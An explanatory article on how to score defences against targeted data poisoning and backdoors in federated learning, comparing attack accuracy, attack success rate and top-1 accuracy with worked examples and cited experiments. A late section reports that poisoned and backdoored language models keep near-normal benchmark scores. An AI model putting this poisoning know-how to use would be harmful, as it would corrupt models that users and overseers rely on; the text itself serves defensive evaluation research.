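# Attack accuracy or top-1 accuracy: how to score a defence against targeted poisoning

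## Targeted poisoning and the two ways to score a defence

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds false examples or puts false labels on genuine ones, so that the trained model makes mistakes it would not otherwise make. In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker wants the model to mistake one class of input for another and is not trying to spoil its other predictions. Comparing the many proposed defences requires a figure of merit, a single number to rank them by. This could be attack accuracy, which measures how often the model makes the attacker's chosen mistake, or top-1 accuracy, which measures how often the model is right overall. The two measures sometimes rank different defences first.

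The problem is especially pressing in federated learning, where many parties train one model together and nobody can check the data each party contributes.

### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning as a way to learn from the photographs and typed text on people's phones without collecting them. Google has since used it to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple to personalise Siri, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks. The participants, called clients, may be phones, or they may be a handful of institutions such as banks or hospitals. A central server coordinates them, and the product is a single shared model, the global model. Training runs in rounds, each with four steps:

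1. The server selects some or all of the clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, typically for a few passes.
3. Each client sends back the altered model, or only the alterations (the update), and keeps the data.
4. The server averages what it has received, and the average becomes the new global model.

In the standard version of step 4, clients with more data count for more. A model is in practice a long list of numbers, its parameters. If client k holds n_k of the n training examples and returns the parameters w_k, the server computes

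new global model = sum over all clients of (n_k / n) × w_k

so that a client with 600 examples has three times the influence of a client with 200. The literature calls this rule federated averaging, or FedAvg.

Federated learning is designed to keep data with the clients, but this also exposes it to poisoning. A company that gathers its training data in one place can search it for wrong labels before training starts, whereas a federated server doesn't have the data to search. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency, explains that the server cannot check one client's data against another's or assess the training data as a whole, and may struggle to judge whether a given client is credible.

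The server might be able to check the clients' models for poisoning, but a model carries traces of the data behind it. In *Federated Art Chase*, a tutorial on attacks against a sketch-recognition model, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) recovered the complete set of labels in a client's private batch from one update, though only with the attack carefully tuned. To prevent such leaks, some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined model. In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) describe this as a trade-off between privacy and security, because the protocol that protects honest clients from a curious server also hides malicious ones.

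### Untargeted and targeted attacks

A malicious client can follow all four steps exactly and still do damage, because it alone chooses its training data. It can also directly alter its update before sending it, which is called model poisoning. The attacker's aim is separate from its method.

Untargeted poisoning is meant to ruin the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, since a model that fails on everything is no longer available for use. Xhemrishi and colleagues simulated this by having malicious clients move every label up by one, so that in a task with ten classes, class 0 becomes class 1 and so on, and class 9 becomes class 0. Such attacks are usually easy to notice because, according to NIST, accuracy and other ordinary performance measures tend to fall so far that routine monitoring reveals the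 problem. Most operators would still prefer to find out before training is finished.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make a model misclassify inputs from one chosen class, the source class, as another, the target class. The attacker also tries to maintain good performance on all other inputs, according to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of federated learning by Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026). NIST defines the term a little more narrowly, as a change in the model's predictions on a small number of selected samples. In the federated experiments on label flipping, the attacker usually attacks a whole class.

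### Label flipping and backdoors

Label flipping is the simplest targeted attack. The malicious client relabels its training examples of the source class as the target class, then trains as usual. The attack requires no knowledge of the model and no special software. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran it on hand-drawn sketches in ten classes, including circles and donuts. Their malicious clients relabelled every circle as a donut and left the drawings unchanged.

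The number of attackers mattered less than their share of the source class. When three of the ten clients were malicious and together held 64.3% of the training circles, the final model classified 12.6% of the test circles as donuts. When five were malicious but held only 21.4% of the circles, it classified 0.6% as donuts, the same as with no attack. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that averaging brings the global model close to the model that would best fit all the clients' pooled data. In that data, a circle is more likely to be labelled "donut" than "circle" only if most of the circles have false labels.

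Those clients adjusted only the last layer of an already accurate model, which probably made the attacker's job harder, so their results don't show that label flipping is generally weak. Tolpegin and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, measured far heavier damage. With 30% of the participants malicious, the share of source-class test images classified correctly fell to 19.7% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, it was 58.2% with the same settings. The same attack can be serious or negligible depending on the data, the training procedure and which clients the attacker controls.

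A backdoor causes the mistake only when the input contains a trigger, a mark added by the attacker. In the sketch experiments, the malicious clients painted a fixed pattern of 32 white pixels into the corner of a fifth of their training images and relabelled those images as donuts. A model that has learned the backdoor classifies a star correctly unless the pattern is present, in which case it classifies the star as a donut. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

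The two attacks require different measurements. After label flipping, the model may misclassify any ordinary circle, so an ordinary test set is enough to measure the attack. To measure a backdoor, the tester must first add the trigger to the test images and then count how many of them receive the attacker's label. That share is the attack success rate, or ASR. The count excludes images that truly belong to the target class, because classifying a donut as a donut is correct. Terminology in the literature is loose, and some authors also use ASR for label flipping. Perifanis and Pavlidis define it in that case as the percentage of unaltered circles that the model predicts to be donuts, which is the same as attack accuracy.

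### Reading the scores from a confusion matrix

All the scores for label flipping come from one table, the confusion matrix, which sets the true class of each test item against the class that the model predicted. Suppose that attackers have flipped circles to donuts, and that a tester then runs the poisoned model on 300 sketches, 100 from each of three classes. With invented numbers, the result might be:

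| True class | Predicted circle | Predicted donut | Predicted star | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (source) | 70 | 27 | 3 | 100 |
| Donut (target) | 5 | 92 | 3 | 100 |
| Star | 2 | 2 | 96 | 100 |

Each row shows how the model classified the examples of one true class. Of the 100 circles, it classified 70 correctly and misclassified 27 as donuts and 3 as stars. The correct predictions for all three classes lie on the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right.

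Top-1 accuracy is the share of all test items whose highest-scoring class is the true one. An item whose true class scores second counts as wrong. Here, top-1 accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total number of items, (70 + 92 + 96) / 300 = 258 / 300, or 86%.

Source recall is the share of source-class items that the model classifies correctly. It uses only the first row: 70 / 100, or 70%.

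Attack accuracy is the share of source-class items that the model assigns to the target class. It also uses only the first row, dividing one cell by the row total to give 27 / 100, or 27%. Despite the name, a defender wants it to be low, because it measures the attacker's success.

For any number of classes, let n(i, j) be the number of test items of true class i that the model predicts to be class j, and let s be the source class and t the target class. Then:

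- attack accuracy = n(s, t) / [sum over j of n(s, j)]
- source recall = n(s, s) / [sum over j of n(s, j)]
- top-1 accuracy = [sum over i of n(i, i)] / [sum over i and j of n(i, j)]

Attack accuracy is one cell divided by its row total, while top-1 accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total of all cells. Each formula leaves out most of what the other uses. If the model had misclassified half of the stars, attack accuracy would still be 27%. If it had classified the 27 misclassified circles as stars instead of donuts, the attack would have failed completely, but top-1 accuracy would still be 86%.

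Source recall lies between the two but does not replace either. In the example, source recall and attack accuracy add up to 97%, and the other 3% are circles that the model misclassified as stars. Those errors lower source recall but are not the result the attacker wanted.

A fourth score, balanced accuracy, is the average recall across all classes. With 100 items in every class, it is 86%, the same as top-1 accuracy. The two differ when some classes are much larger than others, because balanced accuracy gives a rare class the same weight as a common one.

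### Comparing two defences

Most defences in federated learning act when the server combines the clients' models, and they are of two kinds. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule, such as a form of median, that reduces the influence of unusual updates. Detection tries to identify and remove malicious clients. If it removes an honest client by mistake, the global model loses what it would have learned from that client's data.

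Neither approach is reliable against label flipping. A rule that dampens unusually large updates may have no effect, because a client that has flipped its labels can produce an update of ordinary size, as *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out. Detection does not have to rely on size, but it needs a threshold for expelling suspicious clients. A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also expels more honest clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues note that both kinds of error harm the final model, because missed attackers continue to poison it and expelling honest clients removes useful data.

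Suppose a tester tries one defence from each family against the attack on circles, using the same 300 sketches. The numbers are again invented. With robust aggregation, the model mistakes 13 circles for donuts and classifies 272 sketches correctly. Detection removes all the attackers, but also a few honest clients who drew good stars. With detection, the model mistakes only 5 circles for donuts and classifies 266 sketches correctly.

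| Defence | Attack accuracy (lower is better) | Top-1 accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | 13% | 90.7% |
| Detection | 5% | 88.7% |

Detection scores better on attack accuracy, but robust aggregation scores better on top-1 accuracy. Both measurements are correct, and further testing of the same two models would not settle which defence is better. A circle that the model classifies as a donut is an attacked error. Detection leaves eight fewer of these than robust aggregation does, but six more errors in total. Hardly anyone would care which errors a doodle classifier made, but they might if the source class were melanoma and the target class a harmless mole. Which measure should be used to rank the defences, and does the choice depend on how harmful an attacked error is compared with an ordinary one?

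## What attack accuracy counts

Xhemrishi and colleagues measure targeted attacks by attack accuracy, the share of source-class test examples that the model assigns to the target class. For example, when malicious clients relabelled handwritten ones as sevens, attack accuracy was the share of ones in the test set that the trained model classified as sevens. In their other experiments, the clients relabelled photographs of horses as deer and images of melanoma as moles. Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024) use the same formula in *DART*, a tool for testing attacks on federated learning with and without a central server, but call it "ASR-Targeted". The name can be confusing, because "attack success rate" has at least five meanings in the literature, and one model can score very differently under each.

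### One model, five scores

The sketch classifier from the previous section shows how much the measures differ. Suppose a tester also has a clean model, trained without attackers, and runs both models on the same 300 sketches. Each cell below gives the clean model's number before the slash and the poisoned model's after it. All the numbers are invented.

| True class | Predicted circle | Predicted donut | Predicted star |
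|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (source) | 90 / 70 | 6 / 27 | 4 / 3 |
| Donut (target) | 4 / 5 | 93 / 92 | 3 / 3 |
| Star | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 96 / 96 |

The clean model classifies 279 sketches correctly (93%) and the poisoned model 258 (86%). For the two ASR scores below, the tester adds a trigger to every sketch. The poisoned model has no backdoor, so the trigger doesn't change its predictions.

| Measure, for the poisoned model | Calculation | Score |
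|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 27 / 100 | 27% |
| One minus source recall | (27 + 3) / 100 | 30% |
| Relative fall in top-1 accuracy | (93 − 86) / 93 | 7.5% |
| ASR, true donuts excluded | (27 + 2) / 200 | 14.5% |
| ASR, true donuts included | (27 + 92 + 2) / 300 | 40.3% |

Attack accuracy cannot exceed one minus source recall, which counts every misread circle, whichever wrong class the model chose. The two are equal only if every misread circle becomes a donut. A published source recall therefore gives only an upper limit on attack accuracy. Tolpegin and colleagues measured a source recall of 19.7% on CIFAR-10, so the attack accuracy could have been as high as 80.3%, or much lower if the model spread its errors over the eight classes other than the source and target.

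A practical advantage of source recall is that the tester doesn't need to know the target class. Xhemrishi and colleagues score their finished models by attack accuracy, but in their defence they use source recall, measured on a small validation set, to decide which groups of clients contain an attacker. They add that a server could identify the class under attack by monitoring the recall of every class.

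### Attack success rate on triggered inputs

The ASR of a backdoor, the share of trigger-bearing inputs that receive the attacker's label, depends on which inputs the tester includes. In the usual all-to-one attack, the trigger should make the model assign an image of any class to the target class, so the test covers every class except the target. In a one-to-one attack, the trigger should work on a single source class. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, notes that the study introducing the Neurotoxin attack tested it only from class 5 to class 2, while most other studies use the all-to-one setup. A one-to-one ASR and attack accuracy both divide by the number of source-class examples, and differ only in whether the images carry a trigger. An all-to-one ASR averages over all the non-target classes. With that denominator, the sketch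 model scores 14.5% rather than 27%, because half of the images counted are stars, which the model rarely mistakes for donuts.

Including images from the target class when measuring attack success rate (ASR) is a mistake. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR as the probability that the model gives the attacker's label to a triggered input from the test distribution. Taken literally, this definition covers images that truly belong to the target class, so correct predictions on those images would count as successful attacks.

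Suppose a test set has ten classes of 100 images each, and a classifier labels every image correctly even with the trigger added. It gives the attacker's label to the 100 images that belong to that class and to none of the other 900. Its ASR should be 0 / 900, or 0%. If the tester includes the target class, the ASR becomes 100 / 1,000, or 10%, even though the attack had no effect.

More generally, let p be the share of the test set that belongs to the target class, a the ASR on all the other images, and r the share of triggered target-class images that the model assigns to the target class. A tester who includes the target class will report:

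reported ASR = (1 − p) × a + p × r

The error is p × (r − a), so it grows as the true ASR falls. It is barely noticeable in an undefended model and largest when a defence has worked. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), a study of methods for removing backdoors from trained models, avoids this error by using only test images whose true label differs from the target. Before any repair, its CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, whose trigger is a simple visible patch, had an ASR of 94.51%. Including the target class would have raised this to 95.06% at most. After a perfect repair, including it could raise the measured ASR from 0% to 10%. On a dataset with 100 equal classes, it would add no more than one percentage point.

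An ASR of around 10% on a ten-class dataset is therefore hard to interpret unless the denominator is known. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveys 183 papers on backdoor defences and reports new experiments. In those on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the defences NAD and PDB reduced ASR to between about 10% and 18%. The survey defines ASR as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, but this definition does not specify whether triggered images of the target digit are included. If they are, a score of 10% could mean that the defence worked almost perfectly.

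Feng and colleagues use a partial correction for backdoors. They subtract correctly classified target-class images from both the numerator and the denominator. Misclassified target-class images stay in the denominator and count as failed attacks. For the sketches, this gives 29 / 208, or 13.9%, instead of 14.5%.

Even with the right denominator, the sketch model has an ASR of 14.5%, although it has no backdoor. The errors come from label flipping and ordinary confusion between classes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a stricter definition that excludes these errors. It counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and that do not already receive the attacker's label. In the example, these are 70 circles and 96 stars. The trigger changes none of the predictions, so the ASR is 0 / 166, or 0%.

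ASR also depends on how the tester adds the trigger. Dao and colleagues found that the code for most of the attacks adds it after normalisation, which rescales an image's pixel values before the model receives them. In real use, the trigger has to be in the image before that step. The code for an attack called A3FL also allowed pixel values between −2 and 2, when the valid range was 0 to 1. The attack became much less effective once they corrected this. Such errors don't affect attack accuracy, because its test images carry no trigger.

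### Other measures with the same name

In research on untargeted attacks, "attack success rate" can mean the relative fall in overall accuracy. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fabricated Flips*, define it as:

ASR = (acc − acc_m) / acc

Here acc is the global model's accuracy with no attack and no defence, and acc_m is the highest accuracy it reaches during an experiment with an attack. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy fell from 50% to 24.6%, which gives an ASR of 50.8%. This is a reasonable measure of an attack meant to ruin the whole model. But because acc comes from a model with no defence, correct predictions lost to the defence itself (collateral loss) count as the attacker's success. Huang and colleagues observe that one of their defences, which takes the median of the clients' updates, has low accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the clients' data differ, even without an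 attack, so an attack that did nothing would still have a positive success rate against it.

Other attacks target a single image. For these, *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, reports ASR as the share of trials in which the model gives the chosen image the attacker's label. With SAGE in place, the Gradient Matching attack had an ASR of 0% to 5% on CIFAR-10. A rate of 5% means that the attacker succeeded in one trial out of twenty, not that the model misreads 5% of the images in that class. For language models, ASR can be the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*.

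Abad and colleagues found the same inconsistency within backdoor research alone. The papers they surveyed, from leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, widely use accuracy and ASR as their core measures, but they name their measures inconsistently, and some introduce non-standard ones without a clear justification. Abad and colleagues list the lack of standard terminology as an open challenge because it makes results harder to reproduce and compare across studies. To compare success rates from two papers, a reader has to check which inputs each rate covers and what its denominator is.

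### The natural floor

Some attacked errors would happen without an attack. Horses and deer look alike in small photographs, and a model trained only on honest data will confuse a few of them. The natural floor is the attack accuracy of such a model. For the sketches it is 6%, because the clean model mistakes 6 of the 100 circles for donuts. Subtracting the floor gives the part of the score that the attack has added:

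excess = attack accuracy − natural floor

For the poisoned sketch model, the excess is 27 − 6, or 21 percentage points.

Even without an attack, attack accuracy depends heavily on the pair of classes. When Xhemrishi and colleagues trained models with no malicious clients, it was 0.07% for ones read as sevens, 4.1% for horses read as deer, and about 25% for melanomas read as moles. The MNIST test set has roughly 1,000 ones, so 0.07% is less than one misread digit per run on average. An attack accuracy of 5% would be close to normal for horses but a clear sign of poisoning for ones.

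Raw attack accuracy is most misleading when the attack is weak. With one malicious client among 15 and no defence, the model misclassified 5.72% of horses as deer. With an oracle, an ideal defence that removes exactly the malicious clients, the figure was 3.36%. The attack had added only 2.36 points, so more than half of the errors would have occurred anyway. One version of the detection defence proposed by Xhemrishi and colleagues lowered the figure to 4.40%, which cut attack accuracy by 23% but cut the errors added by the attack by 56%. With five malicious clients, the undefended model scored 38.40% and the oracle 3.74%, so the errors that would have occurred anyway made little difference.

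Measuring a small excess also requires repeated runs. The 4.40% is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.35 points. The gap between this defence and the oracle was 1.04 points, too small to show that the defence did worse.

The floor can come from a clean model or an oracle, depending on what the tester wants to know. A clean model learns from all the clients, including those that would otherwise have been malicious, so it shows what would have happened if nobody had attacked. An oracle learns without the malicious clients' data, so it is the fairer standard for a defence that removes clients. In the horse experiment with one attacker, the excess is 2.36 points over the oracle but 1.62 over the clean model. The excess can also be negative. On the skin images, the detection defence had a lower attack accuracy than the oracle. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this to the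 defence removing some honest clients whose unusual data had biased the model.

A low attack accuracy may reflect a weak attack rather than a good defence, so the undefended model's score also matters. *SAGE* makes this point about an attack called Feature Collision, which had a lower success rate than other attacks even with no defence. A complete result therefore gives the attack accuracy of the defended model, the undefended model, and a clean model or an oracle.

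If all the defences face the same attack on the same data, subtracting the floor does not change their ranking, because it lowers every score by the same amount. The excess is useful for comparing results across different pairs of classes, and for judging how much of the attack's effect a defence has undone. The raw figure is the better measure of harm, because a patient whose melanoma is mistaken for a mole is harmed just as much if a clean model would have made the same mistake.

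## Why top-1 accuracy barely registers a targeted attack

Even a very successful targeted attack may lower top-1 accuracy only slightly. Each horse that the model misclassifies as a deer counts as an error, but top-1 accuracy is calculated over the whole test set, and the source class (here, horses) is usually a small part of it.

### The dilution formula

Top-1 accuracy is an average of the per-class recalls, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. If p_i is the share of the test set that belongs to class i, then:

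top-1 accuracy = sum over i of p_i × (recall of class i)

Suppose that an attack raises attack accuracy by d percentage points and causes no other new errors. Some of the additional attacked errors are source-class items that the model used to classify correctly, and each of these costs one correct prediction. Others may be items that it already misread as some other class. These cost nothing, because one wrong prediction has replaced another. Top-1 accuracy therefore falls furthest when the model used to classify all of them correctly. With p as the source class's share of the test set:

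fall in top-1 accuracy ≤ p × d

The table gives this upper limit, in percentage points, for a weak attack, a strong one and a complete success.

| Source class | Share of test set (p) | d = 10 | d = 50 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 equal classes | 10% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| One of 100 equal classes | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One of 1,000 equal classes | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| A rare class, 20 images out of 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

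The same limit applies when comparing two defences. On ten equal classes, a defence that lowers attack accuracy by 10 points more than its rival gains at most 1 point of top-1 accuracy from that. If it also loses 2 points elsewhere, it will rank below the rival on top-1 accuracy. On 100 classes, a loss of 0.2 points is enough to put it behind.

Perifanis and Pavlidis compared this kind of calculation with results from their sketch classifier. When all ten clients were malicious, attack accuracy rose from 0.6% to 97.8%. Circles made up a tenth of the 5,000 test images, so the formula gives a maximum fall of 9.72 points in top-1 accuracy. The actual fall was 9.70 points, from 97.62% to 87.92%, which is one image short of the limit. With three malicious clients, the limit was 1.2 points and the fall was 1.14.

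### Why the fall is often smaller still

In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, top-1 accuracy fell by much less than the newly misclassified source-class images alone would suggest. They divided the CIFAR-10 training images at random among 50 clients, and the server chose five clients in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats. With 40% of the clients malicious, source recall dropped by 69.2 points to 0%, averaged over ten runs, so the final model recognised no dogs. Its top-1 accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 78.3% without an attack.

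Dogs are a tenth of the test set, so the drop in accuracy on dogs should have lowered top-1 accuracy by 6.9 points, but it fell by only 3.9. The model must have classified roughly 300 more of the 10,000 test images correctly across the other nine classes, which raised top-1 accuracy by about 3 points.

Most of that gain probably came from the cats. A model poisoned this way predicts "cat" more often for any image that could be either animal, so it mislabels more dogs but also correctly labels some cats that a clean model would have misread as dogs. Tolpegin and colleagues measured this effect directly in milder attacks on six pairs of classes. The last column below is calculated from their changes in recall, including the very small changes in the other eight classes.

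| Relabelling | Source images misread as target without an attack | Change in source recall (points) | Change in target recall (points) | Resulting change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane as bird | 16 | −6.28 | +1.58 | −0.44 |
| Automobile as truck | 56 | −6.22 | +2.28 | −0.38 |
| Dog as cat | 200 | −6.12 | +3.00 | −0.30 |
| Trouser as dress | 18 | −2.23 | +0.25 | −0.20 |
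| Coat as shirt | 51 | −9.96 | +2.40 | −0.75 |
| Shirt as T-shirt | 118 | −8.87 | +2.59 | −0.61 |

The three CIFAR-10 attacks did almost the same damage to the source class, but the attack on dogs lowered top-1 accuracy the least because recall on cats, the target class, rose the most. In both datasets, the gain in target recall offset more of the source-class loss for classes that a clean model already confuses. It offset 25%, 37% and 49% of the loss on CIFAR-10, in the order of the table, and 11%, 24% and 29% on Fashion-MNIST. Six pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is expected, since a target class can only gain if the clean model misclassified some of it. The clean sketch classifier was right 97.6% of the time and had few misclassified donuts to recover, which is probably why its accuracy fell almost to the limit.

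Top-1 accuracy is thus least sensitive when the source and target classes look alike, and an attacker may well choose such a pair.

Other overall scores also average the damage over every class. Feng and colleagues began by scoring their targeted attack with F1. For a single class, F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

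Their malicious clients relabelled sevens as fours. They write that overall performance was "not significantly dropped" even with 90% of the clients malicious, and they used attack accuracy instead. They may be using "significantly" loosely. If an otherwise perfect model classified every seven as a four, F1 would be 0 for sevens and 0.67 for fours. The average over ten digits would fall from 1 to 0.87, which is a visible drop but a small one for a model that can no longer recognise a seven.

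### Balanced accuracy

Because balanced accuracy weights all K classes equally, the share p in the formula becomes 1/K:

fall in balanced accuracy ≤ d / K

This makes a large difference when the source class is rare. If the 20 images in the first table belong to one of five classes, an attack with d = 50 can lower top-1 accuracy by at most 0.1 points but balanced accuracy by up to 10 points.

Balanced accuracy also keeps gains in a large target class from hiding the damage. Suppose a test set has 100 melanomas, 2,000 harmless moles and 400 images of a third condition. After an attack, the model misreads 50 more melanomas as moles. Because it now predicts melanoma less often, it also correctly classifies 60 moles that it used to misread as melanomas. The net gain of ten correct predictions raises top-1 accuracy by 0.4 points. But melanoma recall falls by 50 points and mole recall rises by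 only 3, so balanced accuracy falls by 47 / 3, or about 15.7 points.

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) give experimental evidence of how class sizes affect overall accuracy. They surveyed 50 papers on defences in federated learning and identified six common pitfalls in how researchers test them. One pitfall, "unfair metrics", is reporting only the global model's accuracy, which gives no information about individual clients or classes. Only two of the 50 papers (4%) reported results for individual clients. That count does not cover results for individual classes, but Khan and colleagues recommend reporting both.

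To show the effect on classes, one experiment kept all 5,000 training images in a single CIFAR-10 class but only 500 in each of the others. The defence was the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging the rest.

| Training data | Attack | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | No | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Equal classes | Yes | 42.7% | 42.7% |
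| One large class | No | 68% | 52% |
| One large class | Yes | 48% | 27% |

The attacked model with one large class had higher overall accuracy than the attacked model with equally sized classes, but far lower balanced accuracy. It still classified 64.3% of the large class correctly, and that class dominated the overall figure. However, Khan and colleagues used an untargeted attack, in which malicious clients sent updates designed to lower accuracy on all inputs. The experiment therefore shows how a common class can dominate top-1 accuracy, but does not measure how much top-1 accuracy dilutes the effect of a targeted attack.

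Balanced accuracy still changes little under a targeted attack when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a completely successful attack lowers it by at most 0.1 points, regardless of class sizes. If the source class is common, balanced accuracy is less sensitive than top-1 accuracy. For example, if the source class makes up 60% of a five-class test set, an attack that lowers accuracy on that class by 50 points (d = 50) can lower top-1 accuracy by 30 points but balanced accuracy by only 10.

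Balanced accuracy is also noisier than top-1 accuracy when a class is rare. If one of five classes has 20 test images, misclassifying one of them lowers that class's recall by 5 points and balanced accuracy by 1 point. In a test set of 10,000 images, the same error lowers top-1 accuracy by 0.01 points.

### Small falls and chance variation

A small fall in accuracy can be informative if nothing else causes falls of that size, but accuracy also varies between training runs. Valadi, Englund and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten clients, two of which relabelled every image of one class as another. They had decided to count an attack as successful if it lowered top-1 accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points. This attack lowered it by 0.06 points from a baseline of 80.4%, while the four clean runs used for that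 baseline varied by about 0.2 points. The attack had failed by their criterion, but they accepted it as strong enough after looking at the confusion matrix.

The results for individual classes were very different from the overall figure. Recall fell from 83.4% to 72.7% for class 4 and rose from 57.4% to 68.4% for class 2, as expected if the clients had relabelled class 4 as class 2. Recall for class 3 also fell by 8.6 points, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

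Attack accuracy has a sampling problem of its own, because it uses only the source-class images. In the sketch experiments, one image changed attack accuracy by 0.2 points but top-1 accuracy by only 0.02. The question is whether the extra noise cancels the stronger signal. The standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance from one test sample to another, is approximately

standard error = square root of [a × (1 − a) / n]

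for a share a measured on n images. Take a test set of 10,000 images in ten equal classes, a model with 80% accuracy, and an attack that raises attack accuracy from 5% to 10%. With 1,000 source-class images, attack accuracy has a standard error of 0.95 points, so the rise of 5 points is more than five standard errors. Top-1 accuracy has a smaller standard error, 0.4 points, but it falls by at most 0.5 points, or 1.25 standard errors.

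With 100 classes, only 100 of the images belong to the source class. The rise in attack accuracy is then about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence, and the fall in top-1 accuracy is at most an eighth of a standard error. Testing both models on the same images reduces the sampling error but doesn't remove the differences between training runs. Attack accuracy is more sensitive in both cases, but with many classes the tester needs a larger sample of the source class.

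### Backdoors and language models

A backdoor may not affect top-1 accuracy at all. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so the share of affected images is zero, and p × d is zero however well the backdoor works. Any fall in accuracy is a side effect of training on poisoned data. When all ten clients in the sketch experiments planted the backdoor, Perifanis and Pavlidis measured an ASR of 54.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points.

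Language models give similar results, because a general benchmark contains few or no questions that the attacker cares about. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 language models with poisoned versions of themselves on three standard benchmarks, at a poisoning budget of 1%. The scores differed by 1.0 point on average and by 3.4 at most, and the poisoned model scored slightly higher in 16 of the 36 comparisons. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, lost some benchmark performance, but less than the same model fine-tuned without poison. The test used only 100 questions per benchmark, too few to measure small differences. Results in medicine are less uniform. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that versions of GPT-4o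 fine-tuned on poisoned medical data performed similarly to cleanly tuned ones on medical exam questions. That holds for most of the comparisons, but on PubMedQA a model tuned on poisoned drug data scored 61.2%, against 67.7% for its clean counterpart. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Where top-1 accuracy is the right score

Top-1 accuracy is practical because a tester can compute it without knowing the source class, the target class, the trigger or even whether an attack has taken place. It also includes any collateral loss, which attack accuracy leaves out.

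Top-1 accuracy is defined the same way from paper to paper, whereas "attack success rate" has several meanings. Comparisons still require the same test images, prepared in the same way. Perifanis and Pavlidis obtained 97.50% and 97.66% from the same model by using different data splits and image-resizing methods. That 0.16-point difference is larger than the entire effect on top-1 accuracy of the attack Valadi and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10.

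For untargeted attacks, top-1 accuracy measures what the attacker is trying to reduce. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) compares an untargeted attack with a backdoor attack on handwritten digits, with 20% of the clients malicious. Under sign flipping, the untargeted attack, accuracy fell to 10% with plain averaging at the server, no better than guessing among ten digits, while robust rules such as the median kept it at 99%. Under the backdoor attack, plain averaging also gave 99% accuracy, the same as the robust rules, but its ASR was 98%, compared with 1% or less for theirs.

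Khan and colleagues describe targeted attacks as much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect only some inputs. This is true if strength means the number of correct predictions an attack destroys, but an attacker who wants dogs misread as cats has no reason to damage the other eight classes.

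## An experiment in which the two scores disagree

Xhemrishi and colleagues reported both attack accuracy and top-1 accuracy when they tested FedGT, their detection defence. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with five attackers, one version of FedGT stopped almost the whole attack, but the model's top-1 accuracy was lower than with no defence.

### How FedGT finds malicious clients

FedGT borrows from group testing, a method for finding a few infected people in a large population. A laboratory pools samples from several people, and a negative result clears everyone in the pool. FedGT pools clients' models in the same way. It is designed for systems with secure aggregation, where the server sees only combined models, and it has five steps:

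1. The server assigns the clients to overlapping groups. In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four, so a client belonged to about two groups on average.
2. In one chosen round, secure aggregation combines the models within each group, and the server receives one model per group.
3. The server tests each group's model and marks the group as clean or contaminated.
4. From the pattern of results, it calculates how likely each client is to be malicious.
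5. It removes the suspects and continues training with the rest.

A small example from the paper has five clients and two groups, one with clients 1, 2 and 4 and the other with clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group is contaminated, clients 1 and 4 are the suspects, because client 2 is also in the clean group. If both groups are contaminated, client 2 could be the only attacker, or there could be several. Using more groups, with well-chosen overlaps, reduces this ambiguity.

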